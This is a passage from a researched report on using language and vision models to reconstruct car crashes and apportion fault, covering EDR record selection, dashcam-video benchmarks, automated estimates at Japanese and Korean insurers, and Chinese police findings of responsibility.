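The second agent must choose among records because one car can store several. A chain of impacts may trigger the device repeatedly, and an old record may remain from an unrelated event. The agent's instructions contain five reasoning steps, which Xu and colleagues call anchors. The agent must understand the first agent's account before looking at the EDR data, discard unrelated or empty records, and write "No Record" if a car has none. It must also allow for a gap between the trigger and the impact. If several records overlap, it must compare their timing and contents and justify its choice.

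"No Record" allows abstention when data are missing, but the answer format has no equivalent for two records that conflict so badly that neither is safe to use.

### One Toyota, six records

The paper's worked example shows why the choice matters. One evening in January 2023, a Honda ran into the back of a slowing Toyota near an intersection, and the Toyota then swung left into an oncoming Hyundai. The Toyota's EDR held six records. Federal investigators had marked one as unrelated, linked records 2 and 5 to the first impact, and the other three to the second.

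In record 5 the Toyota slows from 24 km/h to about 3 km/h, and the driver doesn't touch the accelerator. In record 2 it slows from 37 km/h to 2 km/h, jumps to 26 km/h within half a second and ends with the accelerator fully down. Xu and colleagues infer that the second collision triggered record 2, which would mean the Honda's impact caused the jump. Anyone who thought record 2 covered only the moments before that impact would conclude that the Toyota's driver had almost stopped and then floored the accelerator. An insurer could use that conclusion to shift blame onto the driver who was hit.

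The team selected record 5, and so did the system when it had the reasoning steps. However, the two records conflict even on this reading. Record 2 has the Toyota at 37 km/h a little over three seconds before the apparent first impact, while record 5 has it below 24 km/h at that point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge inconsistencies in the data, but their summary of the crash uses speeds of 37 and 2 km/h, which match the record they rejected. Record 5 may still be the better choice, but an expert who relied on it in a dispute should expect questions about the difference of more than 13 km/h.

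The explanations need checking as well as the answers. In one run the second agent correctly chose record 5 but took the Toyota's sharp steering angle as a sign that the collision had destabilised the car. Xu and colleagues think the driver was preparing to turn left. The run still counted as correct because the scoring covered only the vehicles and record numbers. A claims adjuster reading the explanation would have got a different account of what the driver was doing.

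### What the perfect score measures

The researchers ran the system on every crash five times with each of the three second-stage models, for a total of 4,155 trials. A trial counted as a failure if it had even one wrong vehicle or record, and none failed. The system averaged 23 to 44 seconds per crash, depending on the model.

Most of these trials were easy. In 238 of the 277 crashes, each impact had just one EDR record, and the input document specified which record belonged to which impact. The scene description also specified which car's front hit which car's back. The human analysts scored 100% on these crashes too. Because these easy crashes make up 86% of the trials, the remaining 39 are a better test.

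On those 39, two researchers working separately made 72 correct determinations out of 78, or 92.31%. They always identified the right vehicles, and all six errors were in choosing the record. Both had more than three years' experience in traffic safety research but no formal training in reconstruction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a benchmark for non-specialists. Nobody has shown how a certified reconstructionist would have done.

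The way the team set the correct answers is a bigger problem. The same two researchers reviewed their first answers, using another language model, GPT-o1, to flag possible conflicts, and then agreed on a final answer for each crash. The 92.31% therefore compares their first answers with their own later consensus, and the AI system's 100% means that it always matched that consensus. If the researchers and the models misread a record in the same way, the score would count the shared error as a success. The team also wrote the reasoning steps, and the paper describes no separate set of crashes for testing the finished instructions.

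Even if the answers are all correct, 39 crashes is a small number. Running the same crash 15 times shows whether the system is consistent, but adds little evidence about how it would handle a different crash. If the 39 were a random sample of difficult cases, a perfect score would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 7%, close to the analysts' error rate of just under 8%.

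A second experiment is more informative. The researchers kept one output from the first agent for each of the 39 crashes, then ran the second agent ten times per model, with and without the five reasoning steps. Accuracy was 99.7% with the steps and 96.5% without them. All the errors came from five crashes:

| Crash | Model | Output affected | Correct with steps | Correct without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
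| 12988 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Striking car's record | 100% | 20% |
| 12988 | Grok 3 Mini | Striking car's record | 100% | 30% |
| 16231 | Grok 3 Mini | Striking car's record | 100% | 40% |
| 21706 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both vehicles' roles and struck car's record | 100% | 50% |
| 31925 | DeepSeek-R1 | Striking car's record | 80% | 50% |
| 31925 | Grok 3 Mini | Striking car's record | 80% | 80% |
| 32548 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Struck car's record | 100% | 0% |
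| 32548 | DeepSeek-R1 | Struck car's record | 100% | 90% |

The steps clearly help. In crash 21706, Gemini made the most serious kind of error, misidentifying the striking and struck vehicles in half its runs. Under a rule like the one in Massachusetts, which presumes that a driver who hits another car from behind is mostly at fault, that mistake could lead to the wrong driver being presumed at fault.

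For crash 32548, the one with six records, Gemini chose the wrong record in all ten runs when it wasn't given the steps. Someone who checked its answer by running it again would have gotten the same answer, so consistency can't replace a check against the original data. The perfect score wasn't entirely stable either. With the full instructions, crash 31925 produced four errors in this experiment after producing none in the first.

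The files were also unusually good, because federal investigators had already measured the scenes, worked out the order of the impacts and linked the EDR records to them. An insurer handling an ordinary claim might have only a few photographs, two conflicting statements and perhaps one EDR download. The results cover only one type of rear-end crash, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying them to other types.

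Above all, the system didn't have to explain why the crash happened or assign blame. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Crash Causation Chain Inference*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce chains of causes, using 4,000 crash cases that experts had reviewed. About 97% of its chains had a valid structure, but its F1 score for the individual elements it assigned to vehicles was 0.824, which suggests that a model can produce a well-formed explanation more reliably than a correct one. The two studies used different data and measures, so the gap between the first study's 100% and this 0.824 doesn't measure how much harder it is to infer causes.

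### Combining recorder data with GPS and video

Video can supply some of what an EDR lacks. *How Emerging Technologies Impact Vehicle Accident Reconstruction*, from the forensic consultancy Envista Forensics, notes that video may show the colour of a traffic signal or a temporary obstruction to a driver's view. GPS adds positions, though its speeds can be badly wrong when the device updates infrequently.

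The data sources are hard to put on one timeline. *Methodology for Reconciliation of Different Forms of Electronic Data*, an article in a forensic engineering journal, explains that they often have no common time stamp or recording rate. An analyst needs a moment that appears in more than one source, such as the impact, and works forwards and backwards from it. Because the event data recorder's (EDR's) timing is imprecise, even that match may be uncertain by a large fraction of a second.

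*Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations* (2024) shows one way to combine EDR data with dashcam video. The method takes the car's speed and yaw rate (how quickly the car is turning) from the EDR. Adding up the yaw rate over time gives the car's heading, and adding up its speed along that heading gives its path, which the method then links to the video. Small errors build up, so a speed reading that is 1 km/h too low throughout puts the car's calculated position off by 1.4 metres after five seconds.

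Video can also provide an independent speed estimate. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* estimated speeds from dashcam footage of real crashes and found that they closely matched the EDR speeds. This is useful because the two measurements fail for different reasons. Wheel slip doesn't affect the video, but frame rate and lens distortion do. In *Dash Camera Video Velocity Analysis*, Cybanski covered both when training a US safety investigator. If a car travels ten metres in 15 frames, its speed is 72 km/h at 30 frames a second but 60 km/h at 25. An analyst who assumes the wrong frame rate can therefore make a lawful driver appear to have been speeding, much as the choice of μ can.

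*Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction* (Cui, 2026) reports the most precise results. Cui, who works for Mercedes-Benz in China, feeds EDR, GPS and video data into a computer simulation. In tests on real crashes, the speed error was below 1.0 km/h, the cars' simulated final positions were within 0.3 metres of the real ones, and the simulation reproduced the course of the crash with more than 95% accuracy.

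These figures are impressive if they hold for other crashes. But real crashes, unlike track tests, rarely have an instrument measuring the true speed. If the comparison speed comes from the same EDR that supplied the simulation's input, a small error shows only that the simulation matches the EDR, which could itself be wrong by much more than 1 km/h under hard braking.

Simulations can also hide guesses. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported crashes in a driving simulator to test automated vehicles. Crash reports seldom give the cars' exact starting positions, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, infers likely ones. If a position is invalid, the program sends the model a description of the error and prompts it again. Inferred positions are reasonable for test scenarios, which need only a plausible crash. In a liability dispute, however, people watching an animation built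 this way could not tell a guessed starting position from a measured one.

### What an expert must still choose and defend

The Honda in the Michigan study shows how much people must still judge after the software has picked the right record. It sped up from about 56 to 64 km/h on a road with a 56 km/h limit, and its driver braked less than half a second before impact. Someone deciding fault will want to know when the driver noticed the Toyota slowing down.

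The expert has to work backwards from the braking using an assumed reaction time. If the driver braked half a second before impact and took one second to react, the Honda was about 27 metres from the point of impact when the driver noticed the danger. With a two-second reaction time, it was about 44 metres away. The EDR data can't show which reaction time is right, whether the driver was looking at a phone, or whether the Toyota's brake lights were on.

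An expert should therefore present a range wherever the evidence allows one, and say which end of it would change the finding. For skid marks, the expert should give the friction value at which the calculated speed crosses the limit. For EDR data, the expert should keep the rejected records in the report and explain the reasons for rejecting them, so that the other side's expert can test the choice. A model can draft all of this quickly, but the expert who signs it needs to be able to reproduce the result from the original data. The expert also needs to defend each assumption under questioning, with a better reason than that the system chose it every time.

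This checking need not take long. A simple program can identify the crashes in which one impact has several EDR records, and these made up only 39 of the 277 in the study. Each analyst reviewed all 39 in a little over four hours. An agency or insurer could use the models on every file and still have a trained reconstructionist examine every difficult one.

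## Dividing fault from dashcam video

Dashcam video can fill gaps in an event data recorder's readings, and it can also be used to estimate how fault should be divided. Researchers in China, Japan and Korea have built systems that produce a proposed division of fault from crash video, and Japanese insurers have introduced automated estimates into their claims work. In tests, the best systems come within about five percentage points of the reference answer on average. But the reference answers mostly come from annotators or other AI models rather than courts, and a system with a small average error can still blame the wrong driver in a few cases.

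### From frames to a verdict

A vision-language model normally receives a clip as a series of still frames. AITP, short for "Artificial Intelligence Traffic Police", shows how a system can get from those frames to a verdict. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, took an existing model, Qwen3-VL, and trained it further on traffic video. The system then works through a clip in stages:

1. A program samples eight frames a second and prints a frame number in the corner of each.
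2. The model decides whether there was a crash. If so, it names the type, uses the printed numbers to pick the frame where the crash began, and draws boxes around the road users involved.
3. The model describes the events, suggests a cause and explains how the road users might have avoided the crash.
4. A search program compares this text with a library of traffic rules and passes the closest matches to the model. This step is called retrieval.
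5. The model gives its verdict.

AITP can return only three verdicts: one road user bears the main responsibility, two share it equally, or there was no crash. Zhou and Zhang count a share above 70% as main responsibility and shares of roughly 50 to 60% as equal, so a 65/35 split doesn't clearly fit either category. AITP can't supply the percentage an insurer needs, and it can't abstain when the clip isn't enough to determine fault.

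TrafficRAG, which Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Traffic Accident Liability Determination*, does produce percentages. Its developers work at Southwest Petroleum University and Sichuan Police College in China, where police have begun to use automated proposals of fault. The system samples three frames a second, and a vision-language model turns them into a written description of the scene, the road users, what each of them did, and any cues that bear on liability.

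That description becomes the search query. TrafficRAG looks for matches among 265 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 671 past cases, and ranks them with a weighted score:

match = 0.6 × similarity of meaning + 0.4 × overlap of words

It then looks for pairs of one provision and one case that fit the facts and support the same conclusion on liability. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, uses the description and the best pairs to write a report that divides fault in percentages. If the description leaves out a red light, the search will probably return the wrong rules, but the report may still read well.

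The sampling rate limits what the description can contain. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres between AITP's frames and 4.6 metres between TrafficRAG's. Both rates are probably high enough to show a lane change, but a brief flash of brake lights could fall between two frames.

### What retrieval contributes

Retrieval made a large difference to TrafficRAG. The table shows the average gap between its fault shares and those in the reference reports.

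| Material retrieved | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| Legal provisions only | 23.6 |
| Past cases only | 15.7 |
| Both | 10.4 |
| Both, selected as matching pairs | 5.5 |

Past cases helped the system more than traffic law did, probably because a traffic statute typically requires drivers to yield or keep their distance but doesn't set their share of the blame if they fail to. Past cases include those shares, but they also carry over the habits of the people who decided them. Li and colleagues list bias in historical cases among the system's limitations.

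The pairing step roughly halved the remaining error, but it also filters out cases that fit poorly with the chosen provision, and one of those may be the case the other driver's lawyer would cite. A reviewer should be able to see the rejected cases as well as the selected ones.

AITP gained much less from retrieval, which raised its accuracy on crash clips from 72.2% to 72.7%. The rules may have helped little because Zhou and Zhang had already trained the model on 1,000 clips with known verdicts, and it had to choose among only three broad outcomes. The rules do make the answer easier to check, because the model can cite the article it relied on.

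AITP was far better on crash clips than the general models in the same test. The original Qwen3-VL got only 19% of them right, because it usually failed to detect a crash. But on about 18% of clips of ordinary driving, AITP reported a crash that hadn't happened and assigned responsibility for it. Zhou and Zhang consider this acceptable because missing a real crash is generally worse. That is reasonable for a system that alerts ambulances, but a false report would be a serious error in a disputed claim where one driver says there was never any contact.

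### Missed moments and fine detail

A model's verdict on fault depends on what it detects in the video, and the most detailed test of that uses roadside cameras instead of dashcams. *CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 250 roadside videos and about 13,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. It tested eight models, including two that were further trained on part of the collection. The table compares the best model without further training to the larger of those two, before and after its further training.

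| Question type | InternVL3 8B, untrained | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 72.4% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Who was involved | 58.1% | 51.9% | 63.2% |
| How the crash unfolded | 61.1% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| Fault | 71.3% | 66.7% | 83.9% |
| Aftermath | 80.3% | 74.2% | 84.3% |
| Order of events | 85.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Recognising unsupported questions | 82.2% | 73.3% | 97.8% |
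| All questions | 68.7% | 62.9% | 76.4% |

Training raised this model's overall score by 13.5 points and a smaller version's by 16.1. The trained model answered 84% of the fault questions correctly but only 63% of those about who was involved. An adjuster would expect the reverse, since it's hard to blame the right driver without first identifying the vehicles. Gan and colleagues suggest that similar causes recur across the training examples. If so, the model may sometimes have blamed whichever driver is usually at fault in that kind of crash, so a reviewer should check that it identified the vehicles correctly before considering its answer on fault.

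After training, the model still missed short, decisive moments and couldn't make out fine detail, such as the type of a distant vehicle. It missed short moments largely because it received so few frames. The paper reports four per clip in one place and eight in another, but clips last up to 70 seconds. Even eight frames can be nearly nine seconds apart, and the key moment often lasts less than two. Shrinking each frame accounts for some of the lost detail. The training also adjusted the language part of the model but not the part that processes images, so it added knowledge about crashes without improving how well the model processes images.

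InternVL3's lead among the untrained models also calls for some caution, because a larger version of InternVL3 drafted the video descriptions and wrote the questions, which may have favoured the smaller versions. Human annotators had to substantially correct nearly 90% of the drafts.

The human baseline is even less trustworthy. Gan and colleagues report that human experts scored 94.7% overall. That average and six of the seven scores behind it are identical, in the same order, to the human results that Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty (2025) published in *VRU-Accident*, a test with different videos and question types. Two separate groups of people are very unlikely to have produced the same seven figures. People probably outperform these models on crash video, but CrashSight can't show by how much.

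In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to explain 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes and other hazards in their own words. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. GPT-5 scored highest, at 46.5%. When the researchers took all 16 frames from the dangerous moment, the average scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rose by only about four points. Some models described actual collisions as near misses.

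GPT-5's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. It correctly explained the hazard in 31% of clips when asked only to describe the scene, and in 46.5% when asked to decide whether anything unusual or dangerous had happened and justify the answer. An adjuster who asks a model why the other driver was at fault may therefore get a different account from one who asks what happened. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

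Video models also need to recognise when a clip doesn't contain the answer. In CrashSight, training raised the score on unanswerable questions to 97.8%, but many of these were about things a roadside camera can rarely show, such as a driver's blood alcohol. A model can learn to decline such questions from their wording alone.

In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested whether models abstain when they lack evidence. They asked each question twice, once with the necessary images and once with some of them missing. The best untrained model answered 67% of questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but passed only 22% when it also had to abstain without that evidence and mark the relevant parts of the images. Some of those failures may reflect poor marking rather than overconfidence. Another model passed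 63% after training, so it seems developers can teach models to abstain. However, the images came from ordinary driving, and nobody in the study had a claim at stake.

### Who set the correct answers

Accuracy figures for fault are only as reliable as the reference answers used to calculate them. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tamura and Shin, July 2026) tested models on the task an insurer would care about most, giving each party's responsibility as a percentage. GPT-5, without special training, was off by 12.1 points on average. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, was off by 4.9 points after training and correctly named the party mainly responsible in 96.7% of cases.

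A language model wrote all the reference percentages. The smaller model was trained on one set of those answers and tested on another, so it may have outperformed GPT-5 largely because it had learned patterns specific to the labelling model. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that the labels are not legal truth and rule out using the system for insurance or court decisions.

They also conclude that the video frames carry information about responsibility that text can't replace, because both models did much worse without images. But the version with images also had people's written notes on the crash, including its cause and how to prevent it, while the text-only version had just a description of the scene. The experiment removed the images and the notes together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

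*C-TRAIL*, a Chinese collection of about 1,000 dashcam videos, allows a cleaner comparison. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, sorted the crashes into six patterns of responsibility, each linked to particular traffic laws. A language model proposed a pattern for each crash, and annotators with driving experience and "basic legal knowledge" checked and revised it. The full system, which ends with three judges that are all the same legal language model given different instructions, matched the annotators' final label 86.4% of the time.

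A simpler version that read only a person's written account of the crash scored 81.4%. Adding a description of the video raised this to 82.3%, and most of the remaining gain came from legal research and the panel. When the written account and the video conflict on a core fact, the system follows the written account. The evaluation therefore mainly tests legal reasoning about a crash that a person has already explained. Three components of the video analysis track the car's own motion, estimate its speed and steering, and locate events in the clip. When the researchers removed all three, accuracy fell to 76.3%, below the version with no video, so a bad description of a video may be worse than none.

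| Test | What the system predicts | Who set the reference answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITP | One of three verdicts | Three trained annotators; traffic safety specialists helped settle disagreements | 72.7% on crash clips |
| TrafficRAG | Percentages | Annotators, starting from AI descriptions | Average error of 5.5 points |
| CrashSight, fault questions | One of four options | AI questions based on AI drafts that people had corrected | 83.9% |
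| Tamura and Shin | Percentages | A language model | Average error of 4.9 points |
| C-TRAIL | One of six patterns | A language model, then annotators with basic legal knowledge | 86.4% |

None of these results measures agreement with courts. Gan and colleagues state that their fault labels are not "absolute legal truth". Li and colleagues call their reference reports "official" but say that annotators completed them, and the videos came from public research collections. AITP appears to have the strongest process, since people labelled each video independently, but the study it cites for its percentage thresholds is about how people assign blame in crashes involving automated vehicles.

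The tests also leave out many of the cases that people argue about. Li and colleagues revised or excluded crashes with unclear facts. Yang and Zhang chose patterns of responsibility that a viewer can clearly identify from video. These choices make the labels more reliable, but insurers also have to handle claims where the facts are unclear.

A more convincing test would start with closed claims and court judgments for which the video survives. Experienced adjusters and the model would each estimate each party's share of fault without seeing the outcome, and the researchers would compare both estimates with what the court or the parties decided. The test would also show how often the adjusters disagree with each other, which readers need to know to judge whether an error of five points is good.

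### Korea's 109 crash types

Korean insurers already have a shared standard that an AI system can use. According to Lee and Lee (2023), in *Split liability assessment in car accident using 3D convolutional neural network*, Korea has more than two million reported crashes a year, and one side bears all the liability in about 80% of them. For the rest, which the parties dispute, the General Insurance Association of Korea offers settlements that its member companies must follow. This avoids court cases that take four months to two years on average.

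The association sorts crashes between cars into 109 types. It classifies them first by how the cars were moving, such as one going straight while the other turned left, and then by the junction and the manoeuvre. The final percentages of fault depend on details such as speed and traffic lights. An AI system can therefore identify the type of crash and look up the division of fault that people have already agreed on, instead of inventing one. This makes its answer easier to challenge, because a driver can argue that the crash belongs to a different type.

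Lee and Lee collected 1,267 crash videos from the web. They describe the labellers as experts, and chose them with a screening test based on the association's criteria. They then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on just three of the 109 types:

- an oncoming car crosses the centre line, with 0% liability for the driver who filmed it
- a lane-change crash, with 30%
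- the filming driver hits the car in front, with 100%

The best version classified 19 of the 21 test clips correctly (90.5%). With so few clips, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The researchers also compared several versions of the network on the same 21 clips, which tends to make the best one look more accurate than it is. With these three types, a single misclassification can change a driver's liability from none to full.

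The video collection has a bias that could affect any system trained on clips from the web. The filming driver had no liability in more than 60% of the videos, and 20% or less in more than 80%. Lee and Lee point out that people don't post videos of their own mistakes. A network trained on all these clips could learn that the filming driver is usually not at fault.

They also judged that the filming driver's own dashcam was enough for an assessor to settle 64 of the 109 crash types, and enough in some situations for another 32. The remaining 13 needed other footage. If only one driver has a camera, the insurer should at least know which of these three groups the crash belongs to before it accepts a percentage split of fault.

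### Automated estimates at Japanese insurers

In 2019 Sompo Japan, then called Sompo Japan Nipponkoa, announced a plan to calculate fault from its customers' dashcam footage. Asia Insurance Review's *Japan* (2019) reports that the system would use video and GPS data to reproduce a collision, then compute each side's percentage of fault from past crash data. The insurer expected to cover about 100,000 vehicles in the first year and to cut settlement time from nearly two months to one or two weeks.

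Sompo Japan still offers a connected dashcam, which appears in its brochure *THE クルマの保険（団体扱自動車保険）* (2026). In a leaflet on the device, the company presents the service as part of an insurance option for crash notification. It remains unclear whether the company ever used automatic fault percentages in routine claims, or whether settlements became as fast as it had hoped.

The insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido launched a crash reconstruction system on 17 March 2020 and described it in the press release *AI技術とドライブレコーダー映像を活用した「事故状況再現システム」の導入* (2020). When a customer's dashcam detects a strong impact, it alerts an operator and sends the video to the insurer. AI then reconstructs the crash from the video, GPS and motion sensor data, and calculates each side's share of responsibility. Tokio Marine calls this share a reference value based on past court judgments, and pays only after discussing the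 claim with the customer.

Since April 2019, Aioi Nissay Dowa has used a system that analyses driving data and helps staff determine fault. In 2023 it added automatically generated videos that explain the division of fault to customers, as it announced in *通信機能付きデバイスで得られたデータから過失割合の説明動画を提供* (2023). An employee phones the customer and sends a link to the video if the customer agrees. In a case study by Fujitsu, which helped develop the technology, an Aioi executive says that employees negotiate the settlements.

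Narrower tools leave more of the judgement to staff. Fujitsu's *Improving the efficiency of accident response operations* describes software that extracts the path and speed of both vehicles from dashcam video, so that assessors start from the same measurements. This should reduce disagreement about where the cars were, though assessors can still disagree about fault.

At Tokio Marine and Aioi, then, the AI figure is a starting point that staff and customers discuss before reaching a settlement. This is meaningful human review only if the employee can change the figure and has time to watch the clip. Automation bias is a particular risk because the estimate arrives early and looks precise. A customer who receives a polished video explaining a 30% share of the fault may also assume that the matter is settled. An inexpensive safeguard would be to have employees record their own estimate before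 they see the system's. The insurer could then measure how often the two differ and who changes their mind.

### What ten percentage points cost

Suppose a driver has lost 10,000 and bears 45% of the fault. Under comparative fault she recovers 55% of the loss:

10,000 × (1 − 0.45) = 5,500

California reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's share of fault, however large that share is. In many other US states, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault receives nothing, so the two rules differ most just above 50%.

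| Claimant's share of fault | Reduction only | Recovery barred above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 51% | 4,900 | 0 |
| 55% | 4,500 | 0 |

If a system wrongly puts her share at 55%, the ten-point error costs her 1,000 under the first rule and the full 5,500 under the second. If it wrongly puts a driver whose true share is 55% at 45%, she collects 5,500 that she isn't owed under the second rule. AITP's "equal" verdict doesn't help here, because it covers shares on both sides of the line.

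An average error of five points sounds safe by comparison, but the average hides how the errors are spread. Tamura and Shin report enough detail to work this out. Their trained model gave exactly the reference percentage for 79.1% of clips. It was within ten points for 90.1% and within 20 points for 95.6%. Suppose all the inexact answers within those limits were as wrong as they could be:

(11.0% × 10) + (5.5% × 20) = 2.2 points

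The remaining 2.7 points of the 4.9-point average error must all come from the worst 4.4% of clips, so the model's error on those clips averaged about 60 points (2.7 ÷ 0.044). Errors of that size usually mean that the model assigned fault to the wrong party.

This affects which claims an insurer should send to a person. The insurer would need to review every estimate between 40% and 60%, where a small error can cross the threshold. It would also need to check a random sample of estimates outside that range, because the model could assign a driver 90% of the fault when the right answer is 30%. Any driver who objects should get a fresh assessment from someone who watches the video.

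### What video can and can't settle

Some disputes about fault are disputes about what happened, and video can end them quickly. In the Beaumont crash, if the waiting cars didn't block the view, a dashcam in Trisha Drury's car might have shown directly whether Kathy Ryan stopped before the third lane, but not whether a careful driver would have stopped.

| Issue | What video may show | What a person still has to judge |
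|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | Its colour when the car crossed the line | Whether the driver could have stopped safely on amber |
| Lane position | Which car crossed the marking, and when | Whether the driver had a good reason to swerve |
| Speed | An estimate from distance and time | Whether that speed was reasonable in the conditions |
| Avoidability | When the hazard came into the picture | When a careful driver would have noticed it and reacted |
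| Visibility | What the camera recorded | What the driver could see |

Speed and avoidability are hard to separate. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the video shows 1.5 seconds between that moment and the impact, a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h was about 21 metres away when the pedestrian stepped out. If the driver takes one second to react, the car covers 14 metres before the brakes engage and needs another 14 to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, so the driver can't avoid the collision. At 30 km/h, with the same reaction time and friction, the car stops in just over 13 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

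A model could do this arithmetic from a good video, but the answer on fault depends on whether 50 km/h was a reasonable speed on that street. The speed limit, the parked vans, the time of day and whether there was a school nearby are all relevant. People can disagree about this after watching the same clip. A percentage from a model doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it is based on one view of what was reasonable, and that view is often left unstated.

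The camera's view also differs from the driver's, although Tamura and Shin describe dashcam footage as directly capturing the driver's visual perspective. The lens sits in a different place, doesn't turn with the driver's head and responds to low light differently from the eye. A video can make a road look much darker than it was, as footage of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, did. It may also show a cyclist whom the windscreen pillar hid from the driver.

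Whoever decides the claim should therefore watch the original recording, including the part before the model's clip begins. The AITP clips from one of its main sources last five seconds, and Lee and Lee kept only the three seconds before impact because longer clips lowered their network's accuracy. A driver who had been tailgating for half a minute, or who had just waved the other car through, would look no different from other drivers in those few seconds.

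## Police findings of fault in China

In China, traffic police usually make the decision that AITP and TrafficRAG try to predict from video. Their finding of fault is an official document that insurers and courts rely on heavily. Officers in some cities now decide minor crashes over a video call, and others use AI to draw the scenes of serious ones. AI does not decide who was at fault in either case. It is hard to find a public account of a Chinese police force that uses AI even to propose a finding.

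### Five grades of responsibility

The county-level traffic police where the crash happened normally issue the finding of fault. The Ministry of Public Security's *道路交通事故处理程序规定* (2008), an earlier version of the national crash-handling rules, made this their job and required officers to hold a graded qualification for it. The finding assigns each party full, main, equal, secondary or no responsibility. If the police can't establish the cause, they issue a certificate that records the known facts without assigning responsibility.

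An officer surnamed Xia from the city of Wuhu explained how the grades apply to rear-end crashes, the news site China.com reported in *男子问AI如何定责 让交警重学交规 AI定责靠谱吗？* (2026).

| What happened | Usual finding |
|---|---|
| The rear driver followed too closely in the same lane | Rear driver: full |
| The rear car hit a car that was still changing lanes | Lane-changing driver: full |
| The front car had changed lanes smoothly and driven on for a while | Rear driver: full |
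| The front car changed lanes without warning and braked hard | Front driver may get main, rear driver secondary |

All four crashes could leave similar damage. To tell them apart, an officer needs to know when the front car entered the lane, which a clip of the last three seconds might not show.

Standard Chinese motor policies treat main, equal and secondary responsibility as 70%, 50% and 30% unless someone has set another ratio, so a change of one grade shifts at least a fifth of the loss. The grade can also determine whether a driver is criminally liable. Under a 2000 Supreme People's Court interpretation, causing a single death is generally a crime if the driver bears full or main responsibility.

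In court the finding is only evidence, and a judge can reject it if other evidence contradicts it, but judges tend to follow it. Yu Lingyun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *道路交通事故责任认定研究* (2016) that judges are reluctant to adopt expert testimony and carry the risk of a wrong judgment themselves, so they rely on the police as much as they can. Yu also describes a long dispute between courts and police over whether a party can sue to challenge a finding. Taiwan more strictly separates the appraisal of what caused the crash from the court's decision on liability. On the mainland, an error in the police finding is likely to reach the insurer and the judge uncorrected.

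### Minor crashes by video call

Most minor crashes do not need a full investigation. Under rules in force since May 2018, drivers in a crash without injuries can photograph the cars, move them and settle the matter themselves, including through a police app, as Zhang explained in *交通事故处理新规5月1日起实施* (2018). If they call the police, one officer can decide the case under a simplified procedure, which also covers crashes with slight injuries if everyone involved agrees to use it.

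Beijing has handled many of these crashes remotely since 2020. The June 2025 issue of *道路交通管理*, the Ministry of Public Security's traffic policing magazine, describes the process. A driver reports the crash and receives a text message with a link to a video call. An operator tells the driver where to point the phone, takes screenshots as evidence and checks licences. The police then decide fault and send the finding to the drivers' phones. An insurance specialist can join the same call, and the insurer starts processing the claim without asking for the paperwork.

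The centre had handled 248,000 minor crashes by the end of May 2025, or about five months' work at its reported rate of just over 1,600 a day. Drivers wait less than a minute for an answer, move their cars within 3.8 minutes on average and receive a finding in about 15 minutes. The service also takes some crashes that involve cyclists or slight injuries.

People make the decision throughout this process. The system retrieves documents and chooses which desk receives the call, but the magazine's account does not describe it choosing a grade. Five insurers that together hold over 90% of Beijing's motor insurance market work from the centre. This is convenient, but they have money at stake in the result, so the officer should settle the grade before any of them discusses it.

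### The 2026 draft amendment

The ministry now proposes to write remote decisions into the national rules. Its draft, *公安部关于修改〈道路交通事故处理程序规定〉的决定（征求意见稿）* (2026), would change nine of the 114 articles. The changes to how police investigate and decide are these:

- One officer may handle a simplified-procedure crash either at the scene or remotely.
- The parties don't have to sign a remote finding. The police deliver it electronically or by similar means.
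- Officers may record a scene with video, photographs, a 3D scan, or a drawing and written notes. They may also complete the drawing and notes after clearing the road.
- If a crash caused only damage or lighter injuries, officers may skip the drawing and notes when recordings give a sufficient basis for the facts and causes. They may also skip them without recordings if the facts are clear and nobody disputes the division of fault.
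- Police may obtain data from event data recorders, driving recorders, remote monitoring terminals and automated-driving recorders.

The draft leaves its start date blank, and the ministry does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. Police practice is changing in the meantime. The ministry said in July that it was extending trials of fast scene surveys to 23 cities in 13 provinces and would introduce them nationwide by the end of the year, according to China.com.cn's *公安部：一般事故现场快勘快撤试点将于今年年底全面推广落地* (2026).

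Access to automated-driving records matters because responsibility under Chinese law increasingly depends on whether a person or an automated system was driving. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while an automated driving system was active. A company that claims the violation was unrelated to the system would have to prove it, as Xinhua reported in *道路交通安全法首次系统性“大修”* (2026). The legislature took comments on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

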